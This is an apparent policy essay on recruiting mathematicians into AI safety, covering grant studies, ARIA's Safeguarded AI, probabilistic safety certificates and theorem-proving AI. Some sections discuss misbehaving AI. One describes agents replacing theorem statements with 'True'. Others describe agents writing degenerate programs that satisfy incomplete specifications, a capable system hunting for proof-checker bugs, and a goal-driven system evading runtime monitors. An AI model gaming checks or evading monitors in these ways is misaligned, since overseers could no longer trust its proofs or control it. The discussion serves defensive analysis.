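Professors seem to value time much less than this example suggests. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed 4,175 professors at American universities, including 703 in engineering, mathematics and related fields. Offered hypothetical grants averaging nearly $800,000, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and had no clear effect on whether professors would pursue new directions. However, most of these professors had tenure, and on average they expected to raise more than $500,000 from other sources over the next five years. The theorist has no such security. The shortest grant in the survey also lasted two years, so the results provide little evidence about a grant that ends soon after its holder has learned the subject.

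Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. For example, a grant's length changes which of the two theorists applies, but not how either of them works.

### From laboratories to mathematics

Myers's fourfold price includes the cost of equipment. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while category theorists need almost no equipment. But the price also reflects the loss of specialised knowledge, favourite problems and professional relationships, which mathematicians would feel too. The total is probably lower in mathematics, but Myers didn't estimate equipment and these losses separately, so we can't simply adjust his figure for mathematicians.

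The loss of standing may be greater. A mathematician's reputation can rest on a few papers that only a few dozen specialists can judge, and those specialists write the references for the next job. Alignment researchers may be unable to tell a deep result in category theory from a routine one. The pivot penalty is consistent with this, because it appears even in fields that need little equipment.

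Mathematicians may also need longer grants than biologists. Myers and Tham's model predicts that researchers who depend less on equipment will care more about time relative to money, and the survey results matched this prediction. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore lean towards giving mathematicians fewer, longer grants.

ARIA attracted at least 16 theory projects from outside the field with grants that probably averaged less than £250,000. Either mathematicians are much cheaper to redirect than biomedical researchers, or ARIA didn't change the direction of their research very much, but nobody has measured how much it changed.

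### Following the people who just missed out

Narrowly rejected applicants are a good comparison group for the winners because both groups wanted to do the work and assessors rated them about equally. If the two groups' research differs several years later, the grant is the most likely reason.

*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) makes a similar comparison for 21 targeted calls by a Swedish foundation, on subjects that included applied mathematics and cybersecurity. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Mancuso and Broström compared the text of each call with the applicants' papers from five years before it to five years after. Applicants moved about 12% of a standard deviation further towards the subject of the call than similar scientists who hadn't applied, but the winners moved no further than the rejected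 applicants.

Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives people new ideas and collaborators, and that many rejected applicants then find other funding. If they are right, AISI's call may have changed the research direction of some of the 740 or more applicants it turned down, while its grants added little. But the applicants in their study may have been about to change direction anyway, even though Mancuso and Broström matched them with scientists whose earlier work was similar.

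Mancuso and Broström's result conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the call for several years. One possible reason is that Mancuso and Broström compared winners with all the rejected applicants, half of whom hadn't reached external review, while Myers used chance variation in the NIH's budgets. Comparing winners only with applicants who narrowly missed funding would make the two groups more alike.

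ARIA and AISI should already have the names, proposals and assessments that such a study needs. Researchers could collect everything that applicants on either side of the cut-off published from five years before the decision to at least five years after. If they followed applicants for less time, they could mistake a change that later fades, as the effects Myers found did, for a lasting one. They should also record who employs each applicant and who pays for the work.

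Comparing texts would not expose relabelling, so alignment researchers should also read a sample of the papers, with the authors' names and acknowledgements removed, and judge whether each one addresses an alignment problem. For AISI, the comparison would show only what the money adds to having a research sponsor, since both groups had one.

The main difficulty is the small number of people. Suppose that after five years, 60% of the leads on AISI's 60 funded projects are working on alignment, compared with 40% of the leads on the 41 projects it shortlisted and rejected. (These percentages are invented too.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 39 percentage points. If the comparison included only the 20 leads closest to the cut-off on each side, the interval would run from about −10 to 50, which includes no effect.

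Funders could pool their applicants to get a larger sample. They could also choose at random among proposals that assessors can't rank. Britain has had a Metascience Unit since 2024 to run experiments on research funding, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends giving such units access to application data and review scores. AISI announced its first awards in February 2026, so a five-year comparison could not be ready before 2031.

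## Whether the funded work is alignment work

Most of ARIA's theorists came from outside alignment and kept using the mathematics they already knew, so their results are the best guide to what the funding produced. Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on certificates showing that a system will probably stay safe. The category theorists Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers have worked out when guarantees about the parts of a system together imply a guarantee about the whole.

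### A certificate for staying safe

Suppose a hospital keeps a stock of a drug. Each day the stock grows by one box with probability 0.51 and shrinks by one box with probability 0.49. The unsafe state is an empty shelf. A simulation could estimate the chance of running out within a year. A supermartingale certificate puts an upper bound on the chance of ever running out, and checking it requires no simulation.

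The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state of the system. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

In probability theory, a supermartingale is a quantity that does not rise on average. If the system starts in state s₀, its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(s₀).

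To see why, follow the system and stop it when it first reaches an unsafe state, so that V keeps the value it has at that moment. Let Vₙ be the value after n steps. V does not rise on average before the stop and does not change after it, so the expected value E[Vₙ] is at most V(s₀). Now let pₙ be the probability that the system has reached an unsafe state within n steps. In those runs Vₙ is at least 1, and in all the others it is at least 0. Therefore

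pₙ × 1 + (1 − pₙ) × 0 ≤ E[Vₙ] ≤ V(s₀).

The left-hand side is pₙ. The inequality holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If V starts at 0.02, that probability is at most 2%, however long the system runs. If more than 2% of runs ended at a value of 1, the average would be above 0.02 even if V fell to zero in all the others.

For the hospital, V(x) = (49/51)ˣ works, where x is the number of boxes. V is 1 when the shelf is empty, and its expected value the next day is

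0.51 × (49/51)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.49 × (49/51)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.49 + 0.51) × (49/51)ˣ = V(x).

With 10 boxes, V is about 0.67. With 98 boxes it is just under 0.02, so a manager who will accept a 2% risk needs to start with 98.

Finding V is usually the hard part. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which ARIA partly funded, uses a computer to search for suitable polynomials. One of its examples is a gambler who starts with 10 units and has the same odds as the hospital. The true chance of ruin is about 67%. The computer took 9 seconds to prove that the chance is at least 38% using quadratic polynomials, and 88 seconds to prove that it is at least 62% using fifth-degree polynomials. This system has only one variable, and the computation needed for such searches increases quickly as the formulas grow.

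The basic bound predates the project, but the team extended it to many more specifications, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again, forever". Abate and colleagues proved that for any specification that ignores the first stretch of a run, however long, there is a safe region that gives a bound as close as one likes to the true probability, but not that a computer can always find such a region.

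The method applies to AI because the controller can be a neural network. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), for instance, covers a network that balances an upside-down pendulum while random forces disturb it. The paper also uses a network to represent V, but nobody has to trust that network because a separate program checks that V meets the conditions.

### What the certificate takes for granted

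The hospital's guarantee depends on the figure of 0.51. If the stock is really as likely to shrink as to grow, V rises by about 0.08% a day on average and fails the third condition. The hospital will then eventually run out with probability 1, however many boxes it starts with. An error of one percentage point in the model therefore raises the risk from 2% to 100%, although running out from 98 boxes would usually take decades.

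In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) designed an alarm for this problem. Their monitor starts with one unit of money, observes the real system, and bets before each step that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the monitor's wealth is itself a supermartingale. By the same argument as before, its wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the alarm is set to sound at 20 units, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore also at most 5%.

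The monitor can also miss real faults. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a building with an 8% heating loss. The version that gives most weight to observations from similar states detected the fault in all 50 runs, typically after about 3,000 observations, while two other versions missed it in every run. They also weakened the controller in another system by 5%. This broke the certificate's condition at every step, but each version raised the alarm in fewer than half the runs. All three versions detected a 20% reduction in every run.

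This kind of monitoring is useful for a heating system that drifts slowly away from its model. An AI system with goals of its own might behave exactly as the model predicts for months and then deviate once. Until then, the monitor would have no evidence that the model was wrong. A certificate could cover such a system only if the modelled state included whatever leads to the deviation, such as what the system has learned and whom it has talked to. Nobody knows how to write such a model for a large language model.

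### Combining guarantees about the parts

A single certificate for an electricity grid would be very hard to find, and engineers would have to look for a new one whenever they replaced a part. They can avoid this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a drug pump guarantees at most 4 milligrams an hour, and a model of the patient guarantees a safe level of the drug in the blood as long as the pump delivers at most 5. The pump's guarantee implies the patient model's assumption, so the combination is safe.

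*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) proves a rule of this kind for a large class of systems that take inputs, change state and produce outputs, including simple state machines, partially observed random processes and differential equations. The wiring between the parts needs its own certificate, which shows that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply what each part assumes. A second rule carries a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one, provided that the simple model correctly simulates the detailed one. An engineer needs this second rule when replacing a detailed model of a motor with a simpler one.

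The harder part of the paper is about stability. A Lyapunov function φ measures how far a system is from its resting point, and it is zero only there. To certify that outside disturbances cannot push the system far for long, one shows that

dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where a is the disturbance, α(a) grows with it, and κ(φ) grows with φ. When φ is large compared with the disturbance, the right-hand side is negative and the system moves back towards rest.

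A small example shows what can go wrong when two stable parts meet. Let x be the error in a voltage, which fades by itself but responds to a disturbance a, so that dx/dt = −x + a. If φ = x²/2, a line of algebra gives dφ/dt ≤ a²/2 − φ. Now feed the error, multiplied by c, into a second device whose own error y follows dy/dt = −y + cx. With ψ = y²/2, the same algebra gives dψ/dt ≤ c²φ − ψ. Adding the two inequalities gives

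d(φ + ψ)/dt ≤ a²/2 − (1 − c²)φ − ψ.

The first device's tendency to settle now has to make up for the disturbance it passes on. If c is ½, the connection offsets a quarter of that tendency, and φ + ψ still certifies the pair. If c is 2, the disturbance outweighs the tendency, and φ + ψ no longer certifies the pair. The pair is still stable, but proving it takes a different function, such as 8φ + ψ.

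Capucci and Myers define "slack" as the amount a connection uses up, and they prove that slacks add when one joins systems. An engineer can therefore keep a running total and check that it stays within what the parts allow. Capucci and Myers leave practical software for later work.

The guarantee assumes that the equations are right, that inputs stay within their assumed range, and that the wiring diagram shows every connection. An AI system that can email the grid's operators has a connection that no electrical diagram shows. A stable system can also be harmful, because the resting point it reliably returns to may be a bad one.

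### Control theory or alignment

Capucci describes the work as "next-gen control theory". Control theory is the engineering subject behind thermostats and autopilots. In a comment on a post by Baez, he said the aim is to use machine learning to manage safety-critical processes. He wrote that the theorists' toolkit mostly combines existing methods, and that the new part is mostly "doing all of it at once".

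Baez, too, said Safeguarded AI was "not exactly about" alignment, though he recommended it to an online user who had asked category theorists in March 2026 for work on the alignment problem (Moby-Dick, in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, 2026). He described its aim as letting people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it does exactly that. Another participant, Jonty Male, suggested agent foundations, a field that looks for the right definitions of things like "agents" and "concepts".

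Baez's description is close to the usual definition of alignment. But the user who started the discussion worried about a system that deletes its own ethical rules, and someone who checks a certificate learns nothing about the rules an AI follows. AISI's two-part definition covers both concerns. ARIA's work fits the first part, stopping dangerous actions an AI attempts, and control theory seems a fair name for it.

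Dalrymple built his case for the programme on that half. In an interview that Baez quoted, he said he was targeting "the critical period in the middle", when AI systems would be too powerful to put on the internet, or even to let people talk to, but people could still contain them if they tried. A contained system would do research and development, and only special-purpose products with guarantees would leave containment. It might design a controller for a grid, along with a certificate that people could check without trusting the system.

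Power grids were also supposed to help with the politics of AI. ARIA's 2024 plan included a simple game-theoretic model of whether the players in the AI race would agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. According to the plan, agreement could become rational if making unrestricted AI safe took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earned more than 5% of its potential value in the meantime. Running a power grid well with such a system would be evidence about the 5% figure. This argument connects control theory to the largest risks from AI, but it depends on the players reaching that agreement as well as on the mathematics. By May 2026 ARIA thought a timely international consensus had become less likely, which was one of its reasons for turning to cybersecurity.

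Alex, a commenter on Baez's post, objected that filtering a neural network's outputs is not enough because networks can be deceptive, and wanted a theory of what happens inside them. The objection is weaker if the only output is a controller with a proof that it meets its specification. But the proof covers only the controller, and people still have to contain the system that designed it. Many controllers may also meet the same specification, and a system with goals of its own could pick the one that suits it, so the specification would have to rule out every harmful choice.

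ARIA partly accepts this in its 2026 plan. It assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but says the benefit "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme is monitoring whether existing alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it can expect the leading models to remain reasonably steerable through 2030. So ARIA is relying on other people's alignment research while it builds tools that could make a partly aligned system safer to use.

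### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that people can model the physical and social world well enough for this approach. In the hospital example, only one number had to be right. Real models contain thousands, and many depend on what people do.

Supporters of the approach have several answers, the first of which is to model less. ARIA's original plan required a model only of the "task-relevant aspects of the real world", with teams of human experts to audit it. An engineer certifying a grid controller needs to know how demand changes with the weather, but not how voters will respond to electricity prices. Because the world is too complicated for a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist, the plan also left experts and AI assistants to build a separate model for each use.

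Another answer is to watch for errors after deployment, as Giacobbe's monitor does. This works best when errors are large or persistent and there is time to collect evidence. An engineer can also leave part of the world unpredicted and ask for a guarantee that holds whatever that part does. Vanessa Kosoy, the one ARIA theorist who clearly came from alignment, gives the example of a learner that uses the laws of physics and a car's design to predict how the car may move, while assuming nothing about the driver. A car at rest may stay there or pull away, but its acceleration is limited even if the driver floors the pedal.

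These answers are fairly convincing for cars and grids, where physics limits what can happen. They are much less convincing for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a person might do after a long conversation with a very persuasive system. Dickson's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to using formal guarantees for general-purpose AI than for the narrow controllers ARIA planned to demonstrate.

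### Studying the agent itself

The car comes from Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a paper on one of the subjects named in her ARIA project. In ordinary learning theory, each question has one right answer. In Kosoy's version, a hidden rule h allows a set of answers h(x) to each question x, and the learner also predicts a set, α. If y is what then happens, the prediction is correct when

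y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

The prediction has to include what happens and exclude everything the rule forbids. A learner that predicts "anything at all" is therefore usually wrong, and so is one that names a single outcome when another occurs.

Kosoy proved that, for any collection of possible rules, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. If there are only ten possible rules, the best learner never makes more than nine mistakes. The theorem assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates, so it too relies on a model of the world, although a much looser one than a supermartingale certificate needs.

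The paper's introduction uses cars, emoji suggestions and data compression as examples and does not mention alignment. The connection to alignment comes from Kosoy's wider research programme. In a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she says she wants a mathematical theory of agents that others can use to analyse the threat from unaligned AI and to prove that alignment methods work under clear assumptions. One of her subjects is traps, which are dangerous events that an agent cannot undo and so cannot safely learn about by trial and error. According to her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, her candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, is meant to make an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

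This is alignment in the sense that Baez's correspondent meant. Giacobbe's team studies where a given controller may lead the system, whereas Kosoy studies what kind of agent would want the right things. But her theorem about mistakes is a long way from a working method, and every step between them still needs a proof, while Giacobbe's certificates already work on small systems. Learning theorists can also use Kosoy's results without caring about alignment. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites her papers from a leading machine-learning journal and a leading learning-theory conference, along with her alignment agenda.

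One theoretical project funded by the Alignment Project deals more directly with the danger. In it, Ben Van Roy plans to model how training can produce a misaligned system. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, explains that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance because the reward was wrong or human oversight failed. If Van Roy succeeds, developers could learn which features of training to change. But his model will have to leave out most of what happens inside a real network, and his grant is too recent to judge by its results.

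Van Roy's project is easier to classify as alignment work than Giacobbe's, because its question would make no sense without the alignment problem, while Giacobbe's would still interest anyone who builds aircraft. But Van Roy's project is not necessarily more useful, since an unrealistic model of misalignment may help less than a sound certificate for the software that controls a power station.

### Telling redirected research from relabelling

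Relabelled work should leave traces in what a researcher publishes. A reader who has the funded paper and the researcher's earlier publications can ask four questions:

1. Does the paper ask something that the researcher's earlier work did not?
2. If one deletes the title, introduction and acknowledgements, can one still tell that the work was for a safety problem? The best evidence is a definition that the researcher had to change because the problem did not fit the existing theory.
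3. Did people from another discipline help to set the problem, or use the answer?
4. If every assumption held, which failure of an AI system would the result prevent or reveal?

The first three questions are about redirection and the fourth is about relevance. A project can do well on one and badly on the other.

Capucci and Myers's paper does well on redirection. The framework is not new, as Myers had been publishing on the category theory of dynamical systems since at least 2021. But James Fairbanks, who works on the same ARIA project, suggested the stability problem, and Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe and members of his group for discussions. More importantly, the general method in the first half of the paper did not work for Lyapunov functions. They had to build a separate construction to keep track of slack, which they say their usual framework cannot express. A mathematician who only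 wanted to describe old work in new words would have had no reason to build it. On relevance, the result could help prevent a learned controller from destabilising a system made of many parts, but it would not reveal what an AI is trying to do.

Giacobbe's project is more of a continuation. The same three researchers had published supermartingale certificates for similar specifications in 2024, before the ARIA grants began. Those certificates showed that a system meets its specification with probability 1, and the funded paper extended them to lower probabilities. The team might well have taken this natural next step with other money. But the answer to the fourth question is unusually clear, because a valid certificate proves an upper bound on the chance that a neural controller ever reaches an unsafe state. ARIA seems to have paid for more relevant work without changing the researchers'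 direction much.

Nicola Gambino's project at the University of Manchester is harder to defend on its description alone. It is about profunctors, which generalise functors, the standard maps between categories. ARIA says that Gambino will build on the team's previous work to explore open problems about tensor products and a kind of differentiation. Apart from the words "Safeguarded AI" in the title, the description doesn't mention AI, safety or any system that might need to be controlled. Based on this description, the project does badly on the first two questions, and the fourth can't be answered.

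But this is hardly dishonest relabelling, since the description openly says that the work continues earlier research. ARIA wanted a common mathematical language and may have thought that profunctors, as they stood, were what it needed. The third question could settle the matter. ARIA funded something useful to its programme if other teams use Gambino's results in the language they are writing, and otherwise it funded good category theory that had little to do with the programme. ARIA lists the project as still active, so either could still happen.

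Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* shows how the test can go wrong. Alignment researchers who read it without her name on it would probably classify it as ordinary learning theory, although she has worked on alignment for years. To judge whether it is alignment work, they would need to see the steps that are supposed to lead from the theorem to a safer agent. Anyone applying the fourth question should therefore let researchers write those steps down, then check a few years later whether anyone has proved the next one.

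## How theorem-proving AI changes the demand for these specialists

The next theorem on a path like Kosoy's may come from an AI system. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When ARIA began recruiting theorists in April 2024, few people could write long formal proofs. AI companies can now produce more of them than anyone can read, so safety funders must decide which work still requires people.

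### Verified software in weeks

AI has also become much better at verifying software. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, discussed a C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000. (A compiler translates programs into instructions a processor can run.) AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct, wrote de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

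*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directing AI agents moved CompCert, an existing verified C compiler, into Lean and rebuilt its proofs there. The work took about six weeks and was done by late September. The first version of CompCert was less than a third as long and took about three person-years. Of the 1,071 messages the expert sent the agents, nearly nine in ten were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction.

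The agents had a complete proof to follow, which made their job easier. Google DeepMind had less to start from when it verified the core cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal. Its system, AlphaProof Code, did in four weeks a job that would normally take experts years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code, which gave DeepMind a head start, and Google has not said what the project cost.

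Agents still fail on some large projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could write programs for 43 software projects and prove that each program met its specifications. The best agent completed 27. Many failures involved properties that depend on several parts of a program, because the agents tried to prove each property separately instead of building up shared lemmas. That was in August, and models have improved since. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that several older benchmarks for formal reasoning are nearly saturated. Anyone planning a three-year grant should expect the remaining gaps to shrink, as ARIA did when it dropped its machine-learning work because AI was improving so quickly.

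### Why funders may need fewer people

A funder that wanted specialists mainly to write proofs now has much less reason to hire them, because AI has made even modest projects quicker. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes one verification project that took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

AISI's plan to attract experts with well-posed problems is especially exposed to theorem-proving AI. An AI model can work on the gap between honest and dishonest players in debate just as a complexity theorist can. The more precisely AISI states a problem, the easier it is to give the problem to a model and check the answer in Lean. Using a model could still be expensive. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI spent $15 million on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would pay for more than 20 average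 Alignment Project grants. But many of AISI's problems may be far cheaper to solve, because few people have ever tried them, whereas mathematicians had struggled with Navier–Stokes for generations.

AI has begun to write and check specifications, work that is often given as a reason to keep recruiting specialists. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes an automated system that produced 11,533 candidate specifications for about 2,000 programs. When Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program was wrong, the agents exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

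### A correct program that empties a bank

Even so, a disastrous mistake in the specification can go unnoticed when the proof is valid. In the example below, a bank's ledger gives the balance for each account number, or `none` if the account does not exist. The program is supposed to open a new account, and the specification requires that account to start with a balance of zero.

```lean
abbrev Ledger := Nat → Option Nat

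def openAccount (newId : Nat) (_old : Ledger) : Ledger :=
  fun account => if account = newId then some 0 else none

theorem starts_at_zero (newId : Nat) (old : Ledger)
    (_free : old newId = none) :
    openAccount newId old newId = some 0 := by
  simp [openAccount]
```

The proof is valid, but the program ignores the old ledger and returns one that contains only the new account. Every existing customer's money disappears. The specification needs another condition, that all other accounts stay the same:

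```lean
∀ other, other ≠ newId → openAccount newId old other = old other
```

This program violates that condition if the bank already has a customer. The incomplete specification comes from an example by Ye and colleagues, whose benchmark uses several specifications together to prevent such gaps.

A human programmer would be unlikely to write this program by accident, but an AI system that has to supply both a program and a proof has more reason to write it, because simple programs are easier to prove correct. Agents in the benchmark sometimes replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is fine when the specifications cover everything that matters, but if they omit a requirement, an AI system looking for an easy proof may write a program that violates it.

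Translation can damage a specification too. Early in the CompCert project, the agents replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which anyone can prove in one step, and the code still compiled. Other agents caught the errors by comparing the statements with the originals. Checking and repairing definitions took about 59% of the AI usage that Wang and colleagues recorded. But a new specification has no original to compare it with, and the people who want the software may not have written down, or even noticed, everything they care about. An AI can show them strange cases, such as a bank with one customer, but they have to decide which ones are unacceptable. This seems to be the best reason to keep hiring people who know how specifications fail.

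Teams that use AI for verification still keep people in charge of specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project. One of its researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, does not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs unchecked, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a similar rule that prevents agents working on a proof from changing the specification, axioms or program without human approval.

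People have to check far fewer lines than the proof contains, but checking them is still a lot of work. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. An expert reviewing 50 lines an hour would need about three months for those 26,000 lines and about 65 years for the proof. ARIA expects the same pattern elsewhere.

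The Riemann proof also depended on a specification that people had written earlier. The checkers had to make sure that Alpöge had not proved an easier statement under the same name. They used two comparison tools to confirm that his statement matched the one already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that produced a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. The European Research Council supported Loeffler, so a public grant with no connection to AI safety helped make the check possible.

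Alignment has no equivalent of that statement, and understanding the proofs matters more in alignment. A certificate for a grid controller is useful even if nobody follows the proof. But a theorem about a training method will rest on assumptions that real training only roughly meets, so people need to know which assumptions matter. The mathematician Daniel Litt has pointed out that no human yet understands the Riemann proof. As proofs become easier to produce, safety funders increasingly need people who can decide what is worth proving, an ability close to the insight that Yudkowsky thinks money cannot buy.

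### Proofs from a prover nobody trusts

A small kernel protects people from bad proofs only if the kernel has no serious bugs. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) describes two serious kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed within a week of each other in July 2026. Either could let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar found the other, which worked even against comparator, the tool Lean FRO recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a different bug in nanoda.

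A mathematician checking a colleague's proof will probably never run into such a bug. But guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to work even when nobody trusts the AI that writes the proofs, and a capable system could deliberately search for these bugs. Safety therefore needs checker specialists more than ordinary mathematics does. Lean FRO has promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Two of the programs used to check the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This work is important, but checkers are small programs, so a few excellent people may be enough.

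### How much work will be left

Cheaper proofs could increase the total demand for specialists if they lead people to verify much more software. Suppose a project used to take specialists nine years for the proof and one for the specification. If AI does the whole proof, each project needs only a tenth as much specialist time, so total demand rises only if people start more than ten times as many projects. That could happen, because the cost of proof has kept most software unverified. The demand would mostly be for people who write and audit specifications.

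Verification engineers whose main skill is guiding a proof assistant through difficult proofs have the most to lose. Proof-assistant developers may be in greater demand for a while, because ARIA thinks today's tools suit human users better than large numbers of AI agents. It wants software that lets many agents work on separate copies of a proof and merge them, and that checks each new result as the agents store it.

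The effect on category theorists depends on what a funder wants from them. An AI system may soon be able to prove most of the theorems in an ordinary category theory paper. But when Capucci and Myers found that their usual framework could not track slack, they had to decide what kind of new construction would help engineers. A funder should ask category theorists for more work like this rather than judge them by how many theorems they prove.

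### Competing for the same people

Safety funders and theorem-proving AI companies both want these specialists. AxiomMath, a company whose AI translates mathematics into Lean, raised $200 million in March 2026, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. The table compares that amount with the funding for three safety efforts.

| Organisation | Money | What it covers |
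|---|---|---|
| AxiomMath | $200 million | One investment round |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | The whole programme, to the end of 2027 |
| AISI's Alignment Project | About £27 million | 60 projects in the first round |
| MAISI | $10 million | Initial funding |

AI companies spend heavily on computing, so these figures do not show what they pay a mathematician. Still, a company with $200 million can probably pay a particular person more than a one-year theory grant would, and it can offer a job that lasts longer.

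Other companies are entering the market. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz names the start-ups &Truth and Logical Intelligence among the companies building AI to verify software, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, co-founded &Truth and sits on the six-person steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. According to Lean FRO, five of the six members worked at Amazon or Google DeepMind in June 2026, and three of those five also worked at a university or at Lean FRO. Companies can evidently hire leading specialists without making them leave their other jobs. ARIA's theory call encouraged people to spend most of their working hours on its projects, which would be hard for someone who already has two employers.

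Companies also help pay for tools that safety researchers use. Harmonic, another company building AI for mathematics, has donated to Lean FRO. Safety organisations can also work with these specialists without hiring them away. In April 2026, Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation joined Signal and Lean FRO in launching Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and entire app.

Less than seven months later, DeepMind announced its own proof of much of the protocol's code, done free of charge as a research project. A safety funder that pays for verified security software therefore risks buying something a company would soon have produced anyway. ARIA faces this risk because its applications now focus on cybersecurity. It would be safer to fund independent checkers, good public specifications and work on alignment problems that no customer will pay to solve.

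### Are mathematicians moving towards safety?

The evidence on whether AI's success in mathematics is pushing mathematicians towards safety is anecdotal and mixed. Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research for AI safety in July 2026, before AI solved either Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis, so neither result can explain his decision. The letter from 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society came eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which may have encouraged some of them to sign, though signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs.

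Other mathematicians have moved towards AI for mathematics. AxiomMath's founder left a Stanford PhD to start the company in March 2025. Gergely Bérczi, an associate professor in Denmark, co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper on a system that solves open problems and proves its answers in Lean (Aarhus University, *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*). AI's success can make mathematicians worry about the technology, but it also creates interesting and probably well-paid work making AI stronger.

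Theorem-proving AI may also reduce what mathematicians give up by leaving their old research. The theorist in the earlier example needed a 62.5% chance of renewal for a one-year safety grant to be worth taking. If AI makes universities value her ordinary papers a quarter less, while her safety papers keep their value, she needs only about a 29% chance. But if her safety papers consist of theorems that AI could also have proved, universities may value them less too. If both kinds of paper lose a quarter of their value, she again needs a 62.5% chance.

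## What happened to the recruits when ARIA changed course

ARIA changed its plans for Safeguarded AI about a year after its first theorists started work, because AI was improving faster than the programme's designers had expected. Most of the theory projects continued, but many lost their role in the software that ARIA had recruited them to help design.

### From gatekeeper to cybersecurity

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the theorists' tools. It paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, due on 1 October 2025. Dalrymple described what happened next in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He expected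 general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA put the £18 million into tooling instead and gave the tools a wider purpose. Dalrymple had designed them for checking systems that control physical equipment, such as a power grid, but now also wanted people to use them to verify software and hardware and to audit groups of AI agents.

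In early 2026 ARIA changed the applications too. Nine British teams had been preparing to use safeguarded AI in the real world, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish and considered extending a few projects, but it dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA said the original applications were meant to show a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but ARIA had concluded that companies would do so.

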